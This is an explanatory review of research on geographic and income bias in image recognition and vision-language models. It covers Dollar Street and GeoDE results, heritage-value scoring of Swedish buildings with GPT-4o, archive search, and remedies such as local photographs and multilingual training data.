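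Kadiyala and colleagues suspect that the favoured countries are overrepresented in the training data or look more distinctive, but they did not count training pictures. The first explanation is plausible for the United States but less so for India. Shankar and colleagues found that only about 2% of the images they could locate in ImageNet and Open Images came from India. The VLMs were trained on other collections, though, so India could still be overrepresented in their data.

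A smaller study compared Africa with a standard benchmark directly. Salgado Uribe, Bosch and Chenal (2024), in *Regional biases in image geolocation estimation*, tested a network called ISNs, which estimates a photograph's coordinates. One test set was IM2GPS3k, with 3,000 Flickr photographs, 64% of them from Western countries. The other had 100 photographs from SenseCity Africa, a crowdsourced collection of urban and rural scenes. The table gives the percentage of estimates within each distance of the true place:

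| Distance | IM2GPS3k | SenseCity Africa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 9.7 | 1 |
| 25 km | 27.0 | 6 |
| 200 km | 35.6 | 12 |
| 750 km | 49.2 | 18 |
| 2,500 km | 66.0 | 37 |

The network placed 29 of the 100 African photographs in high-income countries, though none were taken in one. With so few photographs, the individual percentages are imprecise (a measured 6% could easily be 2% or 12%), but the differences are far too large to be due to chance.

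The two collections also differ in subject matter. Flickr has many holiday pictures, while SenseCity Africa exists to document the problems of African cities, so the comparison within the Flickr set is more informative. There, the network placed 35% of the photographs from sub-Saharan Africa in the West, but only 9% of those from high-income countries in poorer ones. This imbalance would be expected if Western pictures dominated its training. But Salgado Uribe and colleagues describe IM2GPS3k as both a benchmark and the network's training data, and they give no regional count of the pictures it actually learned from.

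### Has the gap narrowed?

Few results by region exist for newer models, and those available do not show the gap closing. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to forecast how well a classifier will perform on unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The classifiers forecast to perform best were more accurate at every income level. Accuracy rose by roughly the same proportion at each level, so it rose by more percentage points on images from richer households. The incomes in this set start at $210 a month, which excludes the poorest homes that DeVries and colleagues tested.

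*TimeSpot* (2026) tests whether VLMs can infer where and when a photograph was taken. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini did consistently well in Western Europe. Further east, several models did well on Germany, but accuracy varied widely on Poland and Czechia. *TimeSpot* attributes this pattern to the density of data and to how standardised roads, signs and buildings are, but doesn't separate the two effects. GPT-5 mini stayed fairly steady across the whole continent, so a capable model can evidently cope with some of this variety.

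The gaps between continents are probably larger. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier benchmark, EarthWhere, that found differences of up to 42% between the best and worst regions.

Some errors come from the language of the question rather than from failure to recognise the picture. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) put questions about African images to several models in English and in African languages. The models always did better in English, by 2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions. The gaps were larger, at 13% to 47%, on two tests of language understanding. By contrast, Kadiyala and colleagues found that switching from English to Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish changed average accuracy by less than 2%. Those languages have far more text online than most African ones, so testing a model in an African language could make its image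 recognition look worse than it is.

### Income or location?

Poor countries have more poor households, so differences in income could explain a gap in accuracy between countries. To check this, DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on only the 2,221 photographs from India, the country with the most images, and accuracy rose with income there too. So location does not fully explain the gap, but a shortage of examples still could, because pictures of poor Indian homes may be about as rare in the training data as pictures of poor African homes.

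Dollar Street cannot fully separate the two. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, give the number of images for each combination:

| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
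| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African images come from low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. Suppose location made no difference and a model correctly labeled 60% of pictures from low-income homes, 75% from medium-income homes and 85% from high-income homes. Given the mix of incomes in each region's images, it would score 67% in Africa and 80% in Europe. That hypothetical 13-point gap is about the size of the real ones Richards and colleagues measured. The assumed effect of income isn't extreme, since Gustafson and colleagues found that one CLIP model's accuracy (a correct label among its top five) was up to 25.7% lower in poor homes.

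Comparing homes with similar incomes removes some of this distortion. Richards and colleagues made this comparison for a CLIP model within two of Dollar Street's income quartiles. The model still scored higher on European homes than on African ones, by about 7 points in one quartile and 9 in the other, so location seems to matter beyond income. But a quartile covers a wide range of incomes, and the African homes within it may still be poorer than the European ones.

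### Unusual textures and dark photographs

Gustafson and colleagues had annotators describe about 14,000 Dollar Street images to find out what makes pictures from poorer homes hard to classify. The researchers chose three typical pictures for each class, and the annotators marked how every other picture differed from these, using 16 factors such as colour, pose, lighting and texture. They marked texture as different in 10.2% of pictures from low-income homes, compared with 2.0% from high-income ones.

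They then measured how much more common each factor was among a model's errors than among all the pictures:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error}) - P(\text{factor})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

Pictures with an unusual texture were 88% more common among CLIP's errors than overall. For pictures from poor homes and from Africa, errors were associated mainly with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting. For pictures from rich homes, the model had more trouble with objects that were too small. Sofas were an extreme case, with unusual texture several times as common among the African sofas that CLIP misclassified as it was overall.

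These associations explain less than they seem to. Judging from the shares at each income level, texture was probably unusual in only about 5% of all the pictures, and thus in about 9% of the errors. Also, the typical pictures were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. A picture that differs from them is, almost by definition, harder for networks to classify, so some link between the factors and the errors was built in.

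Some experimental evidence suggests that reliance on texture contributes to the errors. A ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture classified 29.3% of the relevant low-income pictures correctly, compared with 25.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The improvement is small and leaves most of the errors in place.

Gustafson and colleagues also tested whether a shortage of examples in a class explains low accuracy on it. For five networks trained on the large version of ImageNet, they compared the number of training images in each class with accuracy on that class in Dollar Street. The correlations were all below 0.25, and they conclude that class imbalance explains very little. This is true of why networks recognise some classes better than others. But the total for the stove class includes stoves of every kind, so it doesn't show how well each kind is covered. The study rules out a shortage of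 stove images as the main problem, but there could still be too few images of clay stoves.

The same study contains some evidence that poor coverage is the cause. Accuracy dropped about three times as much for classes whose appearance varied most between income levels as for those that varied least. Roofs, ceilings and floors were among the most variable classes, while pens and phones looked much the same in every home. If dark or cluttered photos were the main cause, we would expect accuracy to drop nearly as much for pens as for roofs.

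### When the label does not fit

Dollar Street labels some objects by their use. DeVries and colleagues point out that "refrigerators" in poorer homes can be pots that keep things cool. A system that answers "pot" has recognised the object correctly but is marked wrong.

Annotators in the study by Gustafson and colleagues disputed the labels of 18.1% of the images. To check whether regional custom explained this, the researchers showed the disputed images to people from several continents. People from the same region as an image rejected its label 49.1% of the time, compared with 46.8% for people from elsewhere. Because these rates were so close, the researchers concluded that regional perceptions of the labels were not a significant problem.

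That does not settle whether bad labels widen the gap. A pot labeled as a refrigerator counts against the model even if Africans and Americans agree that the label is wrong. The annotators rejected 83.5% of the refrigerator labels they judged and 78% of the sofa labels. Such labels would widen the gap if they were more common in photos of poor homes, and the refrigerator labels suggest that they sometimes are.

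A further problem with testing ImageNet classifiers on Dollar Street is that someone has to translate Dollar Street's classes into ImageNet's. In the translation that Richards and colleagues used, "roof" becomes "tile roof", "source of cool" becomes "electric fan" and "washing clothes" becomes "washing machine". ImageNet also has a class for thatch, but a network that gives that answer for a thatched roof is marked wrong. For a picture of someone washing clothes in a basin, the only answer marked right is "washing machine". This translation suits well-equipped homes, so it would lower the scores of poorer ones whatever the network had learned. It may also have held back overall progress on Dollar Street, since even a perfect classifier could not reach 100%.

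GeoDE's translation accepts a wider range of answers. For a picture of a religious building, "mosque", "church", "monastery", "bell tower" and "altar" all count as correct. This could be another reason for GeoDE's smaller gap. But unsuitable translations cannot explain the whole gap on Dollar Street, because the CLIP models chose from Dollar Street's original class names and the best of them still had a gap of 17 points.

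### Training on one continent and testing on another

If pictures from under-photographed regions were simply harder, they would be hard for every network. A network trained in the region would struggle with them as well. Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker, in *GeoNet*, provide this comparison for the United States and Asia. They used photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as living rooms, castles and markets, and of 600 kinds of object, and trained one ResNet-50 on each continent's pictures. The percentages correct were:

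| Training pictures | Scenes, US test | Scenes, Asian test | Objects, US test | Objects, Asian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 56.4 | 36.3 | 56.4 | 37.0 |
| Asia | 21.0 | 49.6 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

The American network lost about 20 points when it moved to Asia, and the Asian network lost at least as much in the other direction. Asian objects were not inherently difficult. The network trained on them did better at home than the American one did, with fewer than half as many training pictures. For these photographs, then, the origin of the training data causes most of the gap. (The Asian scene network may have done so badly in America partly because its labels came from Flickr tags, which contain more mistakes than labels checked by people.)

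The result is less certain for poor households. Kalluri and colleagues took their pictures from Flickr, where they found few images from many of Asia's poorer countries. People who post tagged photographs from Tokyo or Seoul probably own common types of household goods, such as refrigerators.

To describe what differs between the continents, they split each picture into an object, $f$, and its background, $b$, and wrote the probability of a picture with label $y$ as

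$$P(b, f, y) = P(b \mid y)\,P(f \mid y)\,P(y)$$

The first term is the context (what surrounds a stove), the second is the design (what stoves look like) and the third is the class prior (how common each class is). Each can change with location. Railway stations and monasteries are more common in the Asian pictures, baseball stadiums are more common in the American ones, and castles differ in design between the two. In one error, the American network focused on the background of an Asian kitchen and labelled it "art studio". In another, it focused on the right object, an oil lamp, but labelled it "bouquet".

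The formula assumes that object and background are unrelated once the label is known. This is doubtful, because wood-burning and electric stoves tend to be found in different kinds of kitchen. The formula is still useful because its third term is easy to change. The researchers built a version in which every class had 200 to 300 pictures, dropping about a quarter of the classes because they had too few. The gap fell from 20.1 points to 12.9 for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects.

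Unequal class counts appear to have caused about a third of the gap for scenes and a fifth for objects. After balancing, accuracy on Asian pictures rose by 6 points for scenes but barely changed for objects, from 37.0% to 37.3%. The gap for objects narrowed because accuracy on American pictures fell by nearly 4 points. The estimates of a third and a fifth are rough, because dropping a quarter of the classes also changed the difficulty of the test.

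The accuracy loss that remains after balancing comes from context and design, and probably some mislabelled pictures. The researchers grouped the objects by type to see which mattered. Food, which they judged to vary little in either respect, lost the least accuracy. Animals look the same on both continents but live in different surroundings, and they lost a significant amount, which points to context. Equipment such as candles and sewing machines also lost accuracy, which the researchers attribute to design. They sorted the groups by judgement and didn't measure how much the objects or their backgrounds differed between continents.

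### Minibuses labelled as cars

Street photographs offer a cleaner case, because the training data contains no pictures from most of the regions in the test. *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* (Nair, Tokas and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on images from six continents. The models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of 3,475 images of streets in Germany and neighbouring countries. Four of them outlined and labelled each vehicle or person, and the other two only drew boxes. The score is the area shared by the drawn and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover, and it is zero if the label is wrong.

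This makes it possible to separate finding an object from naming it. Nair and colleagues scored the models again after merging labels that are easy to confuse, so that any four-wheeled vehicle counted as a match for any other. For one of the models, the average scores were:

| Object | Europe | Africa | Europe, merged labels | Africa, merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
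| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The model outlined African buses almost as well as European ones, but often labelled the African ones as cars. Minibuses are common in many African cities, and they resemble the vans that European annotators might have labelled as cars. Some motorcycles in Africa and Asia have thin wheels, and the model labelled them as bicycles.

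The training data contained no African cars, yet the model scored only 0.04 lower on them than on European cars. A lack of local examples does little harm when local objects look like those in the training data. For buses, even a modest number of correctly labeled minibuses might have helped.

Wrong labels explain only part of the variation between continents. In this model, merging the labels removed 90% of the variation for buses, but 39% for motorcycles and only 10% for bicycles. Another model, Faster R-CNN, already performed well on African buses, and merging the labels increased the variation by 32%. There are also only 154 African images, containing 80 buses, so a few streets full of minibuses could have a large effect.

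The problem of unsuitable labels appears again in this study, at the boundary between two classes. Whether a 14-seat minibus is a small bus or a large car is partly a matter of convention. The researchers suggest that anyone using a European model elsewhere should ask it for broader categories, such as "four-wheeler". This avoids the error because the model no longer has to separate buses from cars, which may be enough for some purposes but not for counting buses.

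### Changing the picture or the training data

Basu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that researchers had documented geographic bias in models' outputs but had largely left the underlying data unexamined. Better counts of the training images would help, especially counts of particular designs, such as clay stoves or earthen houses. Even perfect counts would not isolate the effect of having few pictures, because countries with few pictures also tend to have lower incomes, different objects and more labels that do not fit. Comparing already trained models on existing photographs can show that a gap exists and rule out a cause that doesn't vary with it, but cannot show how much each cause contributes when the causes vary together.

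One way to avoid this problem is to change only one part of the picture. Niccoli and colleagues used an image editor to insert a person into the foreground of 329 photographs, 47 from each of seven parts of the world. They varied the person's apparent race, gender and clothing but kept the place the same. When the person did not match the region, the share of model guesses within 2,500 km of the correct location fell by 16% to 47%. For some groups, inserting a person who did match the region raised that share. Blocking part of the view and slightly changing the background explained only part of the drop.

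The models evidently use the people in an image to infer where it was taken, especially when the rest of the scene offers few clues. This would reduce accuracy most in places whose streets and buildings the models have learned least about. But the experiment didn't vary the training data, so it can't show how the models came to rely on people.

Richards and colleagues instead varied the data, taking a network trained on ImageNet and training it further on equal-sized samples of Dollar Street in which the Western share ranged from half to all. The gap between Europe and Africa roughly doubled as the Western share rose. This is the most direct evidence that imbalance can produce the kind of gap that DeVries and colleagues first measured. But the experiment was small, with a few dozen classes, and the added training pictures came from the same photographers as the test pictures and had the same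 peculiar labels. A network trained on pots labelled "refrigerator" will learn to call them refrigerators, which reduces the gap without making the network better at recognising pots.

Replacing African and Asian pictures with Western ones also reduces both the number of pictures from those regions and the variety of stoves, roofs and sofas in the training data. Separating the two effects would require a comparison within one class. Researchers could add 500 pictures of gas stoves in African kitchens to one copy of the training set and 500 pictures of clay stoves from anywhere to another, then test both networks on clay stoves in Africa. If the first network improved as much as the second, the kitchen setting would matter more than the type of stove.

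## What happens when these models are used to record and value buildings?

Heritage agencies and archives have begun using image models to decide which buildings deserve attention and to label photographs faster than volunteers can. Errors can do two kinds of harm. A model can provide worse service by missing a building or filing its photograph where nobody will find it. It can also misrepresent a sacred or lived-in building by giving it a demeaning or trivial name. BLIP-2 did this when it captioned the mosque at Djenné as a sand castle, as did the networks that suggested "slum" for people's homes in the tests by Greene and colleagues. Fixing one harm may not fix the other. For example, blocking the word "slum" removes an insulting label from a home without supplying a correct one.

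### Scoring Sweden's buildings

Sweden has no complete register of buildings with heritage value. This became a problem when the European Union required its members to plan the renovation of their building stock, because new windows or insulation can spoil an old façade. In *Using street view images and visual LLMs to predict heritage values*, Johansson, Mangold and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to help the Swedish National Heritage Board fill this gap. They gave the model 281,018 Google Street View images of blocks of flats and non-residential buildings and had it complete a form for each one. The form, based partly on official checklists, covered age, style, materials and ornament, and included a heritage score from 1 to 100.

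After removing poor views, the researchers had results for 154,710 energy certificates. Some certificates cover several buildings, so the researchers gave each certificate the highest score among its buildings. The board treated a score of 50 or more as a sign of heritage value. It chose this threshold to add only about 1% of the national building stock to the buildings it already counted because of their age or official protection.

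The result depends heavily on the threshold because GPT mostly gave round scores. About 77% of the added floor area scored exactly 50. A threshold of 60 would have excluded that 77%, while a threshold of 40 would have nearly tripled the added area.

The table gives the percentage of certificates that reached the threshold, by location, average disposable income in the neighbourhood (in Swedish kronor per person per year) and façade material:

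| Built | Stockholm | Elsewhere | Income under 300,000 | Income over 600,000 | Wood | Plaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1900 | 69.0 | 41.5 | 34.6 | 78.0 | 24.8 | 53.3 |
| 1900–1919 | 65.2 | 35.9 | 30.8 | 69.9 | 15.3 | 47.1 |
| 1920–1944, except 1929 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 4.3 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 5.6 |
| 1945–1959 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| All periods | 16.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 36.1 | 3.2 | 8.6 |

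Stockholm's lead comes partly from its older buildings. If its buildings of each age had reached the threshold at the same rate as those elsewhere, its overall share would have been 10.1%. Age therefore accounts for a little under half of the 12-point gap. The rest could be bias, but Stockholm may also have more buildings that experts would value, since new styles often appeared there first. Material could matter too, because pre-1900 buildings with plaster façades reached the threshold about twice as often as wooden ones, and wooden buildings are probably more common outside Stockholm.

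The income gap also remains among buildings of similar age, at least those built before 1945. However, Johansson and colleagues point out that richer Swedes tend to live in buildings with high heritage value. Many of the richest neighbourhoods are probably in Stockholm, so the two comparisons may partly measure the same thing. A fairer test would take buildings that experts had rated equally and check whether GPT gave lower scores to those in poorer areas.

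Stockholm does have expert ratings of its buildings, in the city museum's inventory. Dabrock, Johansson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Building Heritage Assessment Using Street-Level Imagery*, used them to train a separate model that sorted buildings into high, medium and low heritage value. Its average F1 score was 0.60 when it learned from GPT's answers alone, compared with 0.35 for random guesses in the right proportions. It scored 0.66 with construction dates and building types from official registers, and 0.71 with both, so the images added only a little to what the registers already contained.

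This test does not validate the national results, because the board used GPT's raw score for the rest of Sweden, which had no comparable inventory to train on. Heritage experts checked a sample from five cities and found valuable features in every building, but they looked mainly at buildings that had scored 50, so they could not tell how many valuable buildings had scored lower.

Johansson and colleagues conclude that GPT's scores reflect a conservative idea of heritage that favours ornament, classical façades and signs of great age. Their best evidence is a comparison of nationally and locally protected buildings. In the national group, 74% of the scored floor area received at least 50, compared with 36% in the local group, whose buildings are often plainer or more modern. The nationally protected buildings are also much older, with an average construction date of 1841 compared with 1921,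 so age may again explain part of the difference.

The researchers attribute such biases to GPT's training data, which they could not examine. The scores for wooden buildings offer some support for this explanation. They were generally low, but GPT gave high scores to buildings it identified as certain traditional timber types whose value is well established in the literature. The form could be another cause, since it covered columns, mouldings and more than 20 other decorative elements. A form with questions about how ordinary people had used the building might have produced a different idea of heritage, although a façade would seldom show this.

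Most of Stockholm's lead had no practical effect because the board already counted every building from before 1920 as having heritage value, along with those registered under 1929, a default date for older buildings. Among the remaining certificates, 2.8% reached the threshold in Stockholm and 1.2% elsewhere. The board used the results to plan for the whole building stock, and considered a few missed buildings acceptable for that purpose. Missed buildings would matter more if a municipality used the scores to decide which individual buildings to protect. Buildings that made up 22% of the nationally protected floor area had no available street image, so the model never assessed them.

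### Searching an Estonian archive

Ajapaik is an online archive of more than a million historical photographs, mostly from Estonia and its neighbours. Volunteers label the pictures but cannot keep up with new uploads. Maksimova, Meimer and colleagues (2024), in *Viability of Zero-shot Classification and Search of Historical Photos*, tested whether seven versions of CLIP, SigLIP and BLIP-2 could help without further training.

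In a test on 17,042 photographs, the best of these models was slightly better at separating interiors from exteriors than networks trained on the archive's own labels. The models did worse than those networks at judging whether a photograph was taken from the ground, a raised position or the air. One CLIP model labelled 98% of the aerial photographs correctly, but it also labelled 58% of those taken from a raised position as aerial. More descriptive class names lowered accuracy as often as they maintained or improved it, so an archive would need its own labelled photographs to find out which names worked.

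For the search test, the researchers used 10,846 photographs and ten search terms of each kind. The score is 1 if every relevant photograph in the top ten comes before every irrelevant one, and 0 if none of the ten is relevant:

| Search terms | Lowest of seven models | Highest of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Common objects and events, such as "farm" | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Rare ones, such as "wetland" | 0.40 | 0.59 |
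| Common names, such as "Tartu" | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Rare names, such as "Jaan Kadakas" | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Random English words, such as "village" | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| The same words in Estonian | 0.04 | 0.57 |

The last two rows are the most informative because the photographs and the meanings of the words are the same, and only the language differs. Someone who searches this Estonian archive for *küla* will tend to get worse results than someone who searches for "village". This difference comes from the words the models learned rather than from the pictures.

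The near-zero scores for rare names are harder to interpret. Almost all of these names belong to people, and each occurred in only one description. A portrait rarely contains any clue to its subject's name, so more training pictures of Estonia in general would not help much. Maksimova and colleagues did not run the same searches on modern photographs, so it is unclear how much the age of the pictures matters.

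A shortage of photographs does not always lead to a measurable loss of accuracy. *Tanawpamana* reports difficulty finding pictures of heritage sites in Mindanao, in the southern Philippines, where few sites have a major official designation. Yet seven VLMs averaged 69.1% at telling similar sites apart, both in Mindanao and in the rest of the country. The comparison includes only 52 sites from Mindanao, so it could have missed a difference of several points. Those sites also needed a public photograph to be included, and the models may do worse on sites without one.

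### A local dataset in the Emirates

One response to poor coverage is to collect local pictures. For *Multimodal Cultural Heritage Architectural Style Classification for Residential Buildings in the UAE* (2026), Kubba, Abu Talib and colleagues photographed 634 residential buildings in Sharjah, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Architecture experts wrote a description of each building. The resulting eight classes include wind towers, which catch the breeze to cool a house, and *mashrabiya*, or carved window screens. These classes would not be useful in a collection of European styles such as WikiChurches.

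Kubba and colleagues report 98% accuracy, or about three errors on 191 test buildings, but the way they created the classes makes this less impressive. They used CLIP to turn each photograph and its description into vectors, averaged the two, and had an algorithm sort all 634 averages into eight groups. They then named each group after its most frequent keywords and trained a classifier to predict the group from the same averages. The classifier therefore only had to reproduce groups that another algorithm had already found in the same data. Almost any reasonable classifier should do well at this, whether or not an architect would agree with the groups.

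The classifier also needs an expert's description as well as a photograph, so it cannot replace experts where they are scarce. Each building gets only one label, though a house can easily have both a wind tower and carved screens. The photographs and descriptions are probably more valuable than the accuracy figure, because researchers could ask architects to label the buildings independently and then test a classifier on the photographs alone.

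### Do machine labels deepen the imbalance?

Machine labels could also enter archives and training sets, so that each new model learns the mistakes of earlier ones. Parts of this process already happen. For example, BLIP-2 was deliberately trained on machine-written captions, and at least one large archive has stored labels that began as machine suggestions.

That archive is Wikimedia Commons. Until September 2023, one of its tools sent pictures to Google's Vision service and offered volunteers the resulting labels. The site stored any label a volunteer accepted. Yu and McDonald (2026), in *Computer-Aided Tagging on Wikimedia Commons*, analysed 595 comments about the tool and interviewed 16 contributors. Many complained that the labels were too generic and that newcomers accepted poor ones. One photograph of the countryside was labelled "green". Estermann (2023), in *Image to Concept*, describes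 another tagging tool for Commons that offers suggestions from the same service.

Yu and McDonald did not trace these labels into any training set. Google Landmarks v2 draws on Commons but takes its classes from the site's ordinary categories, which volunteers create by hand.

The best evidence on what would happen next is a simulation. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) trained a model, had it label new images, added these and some human-labelled images to the training set, and trained again. The effect depends on how the model labels ambiguous pictures. In the earlier example, 180 castles and 60 mosques looked alike. A model that always picks the likelier label would record all 240 as castles, and the next model would learn from 240 castles and no mosques. If it instead labelled a random quarter of them "mosque", many individual labels would be wrong, but the overall proportions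 would stay the same.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that, under certain assumptions, the growth in bias has a limit however many rounds there are:

$$\text{growth in bias} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Here $m$ is the number of new images that people label in each round, $k$ is the number that the model labels, and $\delta$ is the most that training can shift the model's bias from the bias in the data. With 1,000 human labels and 4,000 machine labels per round, a model that over-predicts castles by 1 percentage point could come to over-predict them by at most 5 points.

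In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs and the model labelled 80% of the new images. After 90 rounds of feedback, the share of images it labelled "dog" rose by only 0.8 points, and its overall accuracy improved because it had more data. Another experiment used pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model gave that label 90% of the time, and after 16 rounds of feedback the figure was 97%. Feedback made the bias worse, but most of the increase came from the first model.

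The simulation changed only the labels, not the mix of new photographs. In practice, a list of important buildings can also affect which photographs people take. *Wiki Loves Monuments* (Azizifard, Gelauff and colleagues, 2022) studied a yearly contest in which volunteers photograph buildings, usually from official heritage lists. The contest had added 2.8 million pictures to Commons by 2021. The six countries with the most pictures were all European, and Egypt was the only African country in the top 30. If an agency used GPT's scores to draw up such a list, low-scoring buildings might attract fewer photographers, leaving later models fewer pictures of them to learn from.

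There is no evidence that this has happened, and the Swedish board did not use its scores in this way. The claim that machine labels are deepening the imbalance among buildings is therefore only a plausible conjecture. Researchers could test part of it fairly easily with pictures from Commons. They could train one model on labels volunteers accepted from the tool and another on labels volunteers wrote themselves for the same pictures, then compare how often each model over-predicts common kinds of building.

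## What happens when the data or the training rule is changed?

If a shortage of certain pictures causes an error, adding those pictures should reduce the error more than adding other pictures. Several groups have tested this by training models on different data. Other groups have kept the same data and changed how a model learns from it or chooses an answer.

How well a remedy works depends on what causes the errors. The model may have a skewed prior, so that it predicts "castle" whenever a picture is ambiguous. Its training data may have poor coverage, with many domed mosques and hardly any earthen ones. It may also have no label for the type of building in the picture.

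### Paying people to take photographs

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *GeoDE*, the test set that Richards and colleagues later used. They paid more than 4,500 workers in six regions to photograph 40 kinds of object, including stoves, dustbins, houses and religious buildings. The 61,940 images include roughly equal numbers of each object from each region. They cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in total.

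To test the effect of these pictures, the researchers took a network that had learned its features from unlabelled images and trained only a new last layer. One version learned from 38,353 ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. For the other, they replaced 29,820 of the ImageNet pictures with GeoDE ones, so the total stayed the same. The percentages correct on GeoDE pictures that neither version had trained on were:

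| Region | ImageNet only | ImageNet and GeoDE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 62.7 | 86.7 | 24.0 |
| East Asia | 63.3 | 86.4 | 23.1 |
| Central and South America | 68.6 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
| Europe | 69.9 | 90.0 | 20.1 |
| Southeast Asia | 67.3 | 86.5 | 19.2 |
| West Asia | 69.4 | 88.2 | 18.8 |

Accuracy rose most on African pictures, but it also rose 20 points on European ones, which were already plentiful in ImageNet, so most of the improvement has little to do with geography. The workers had all followed the same instructions to photograph a single well-lit object filling at least a quarter of the frame, so the GeoDE training pictures resembled the test pictures in style. The gap between Europe and Africa fell from 7.2 points to 3.3, but only because errors became rarer everywhere. Before the change, the network made about a quarter more errors on African pictures than on European ones,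 and afterward it made about a third more.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of style from that of geography. They added one region's pictures at a time, removing the same number from ImageNet, and tested each resulting classifier on that region and on Europe (or on the Americas, when the added pictures were European). Accuracy rose in both places, but more in the region that had supplied the pictures, which is good evidence that local pictures matter. Accuracy was still rising when the pictures ran out. With East Asian pictures, the class that improved most proportionally was religious buildings, many of which are temples and monasteries in that region.

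Accuracy also improved on photos from another source, Dollar Street, where the average across 13 kinds of object rose from 60% to 69%. Light fixtures went from 36% to 63% and houses from 88% to 91%, but stoves fell from 89% to 85%. The drop for stoves may be partly due to the instructions given to workers. They had sent too few photos of stoves at first, so the researchers defined a stove as "any cooking surface either electric, gas, induction", which leaves out stoves that burn wood or charcoal. The results are by object, not by income or region, so they do not show whether the gap between rich and poor homes narrowed.

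A classifier needs fewer training pictures when they come from the same source as the pictures it will be used on. Ramaswamy and colleagues needed 3,000 GeoDE pictures to train a classifier that did as well on Dollar Street as one trained on 250 Dollar Street pictures. An archive might therefore gain more from labelling a few hundred of its own photographs than from downloading thousands from elsewhere.

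Commissioned pictures can improve coverage and even out the class counts. They can also supply a missing label if someone adds the class to the list. A classifier trained on GeoDE's labels would not learn to tell a mosque from a church, because GeoDE puts temples, churches, mosques and stupas in one class. At GeoDE's price, 500 photographs of earthen mosques would cost $540, but few of the workers who took its pictures live near one. Most of GeoDE's African pictures came from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

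### Dropping the English filter

Developers discard many web pictures because their captions are not in English. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this filtering. They trained SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, on three versions of a large Google collection: English captions only, captions in all languages, and captions in all languages with the non-English ones translated into English. Each model processed ten billion image-caption pairs.

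In two examples from Pouget and colleagues, the English-only model labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. A model trained on all languages named both correctly. In these two cases at least, the English-only model mistook a landmark for a similar one that is prominent in English captions, and changing the data removed the error. Pouget and colleagues report that such errors tended to favour landmarks in English-speaking countries, but do not give a count.

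The table gives the percentages correct, averaged over three training runs:

| Test | English only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks from 84 countries | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Finding the right caption for a COCO image | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The landmark score rose by 5.6 points with the translated captions. The last two columns use the same pictures, so more than half of that gain came from the wording of the captions. The test uses the landmarks' English names, which puts a model that has learned a tower's name only in Persian at a disadvantage.

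The researchers also tested the image encoders on their own, training a simple classifier on each to recognise countries from 25 GeoDE photographs per country. The classifier was right 23.2% of the time with the English-only encoder and 36.5% of the time with the encoder trained on translated data. This test used no captions, so the English-only encoder had evidently learned less about how countries differ in appearance.

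On Dollar Street, the English-only model correctly classified 29.9% of pictures from the poorest homes and 62.4% of those from the richest. Changing only the data, by training on the translated set, narrowed this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points, so most of it remained.

Scores fell by about 2 points on ImageNet and 5 on COCO. Pouget and colleagues suggest training on the global data first and finishing with English, which they say improves cultural understanding without lowering scores on the standard tests. It does, but it gives up much of the benefit. With English for the last sixth of training, ImageNet accuracy was 70.3%, about the same as for the English-only model, while landmark accuracy was 45.9%. Mixing the English and translated collections equally throughout training seems a better compromise, at 69.7% on ImageNet and 48.3% on landmarks, though it means training a new model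 from scratch.

### More variety, or more training?

A global collection could help because it has a different mix of pictures or simply because it has more of them. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) varied the number of pictures while keeping the mix the same. They collected 100 billion image-caption pairs in many languages and drew random samples of one billion and ten billion. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, which meant 100 passes through the smallest sample and one through the full collection. A given concept came up about equally often in every training run, but the larger collections had more distinct pictures of it, so the experiment is an unusually direct test of variety.

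For their largest model, the percentages correct were:

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| Landmarks | 51.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
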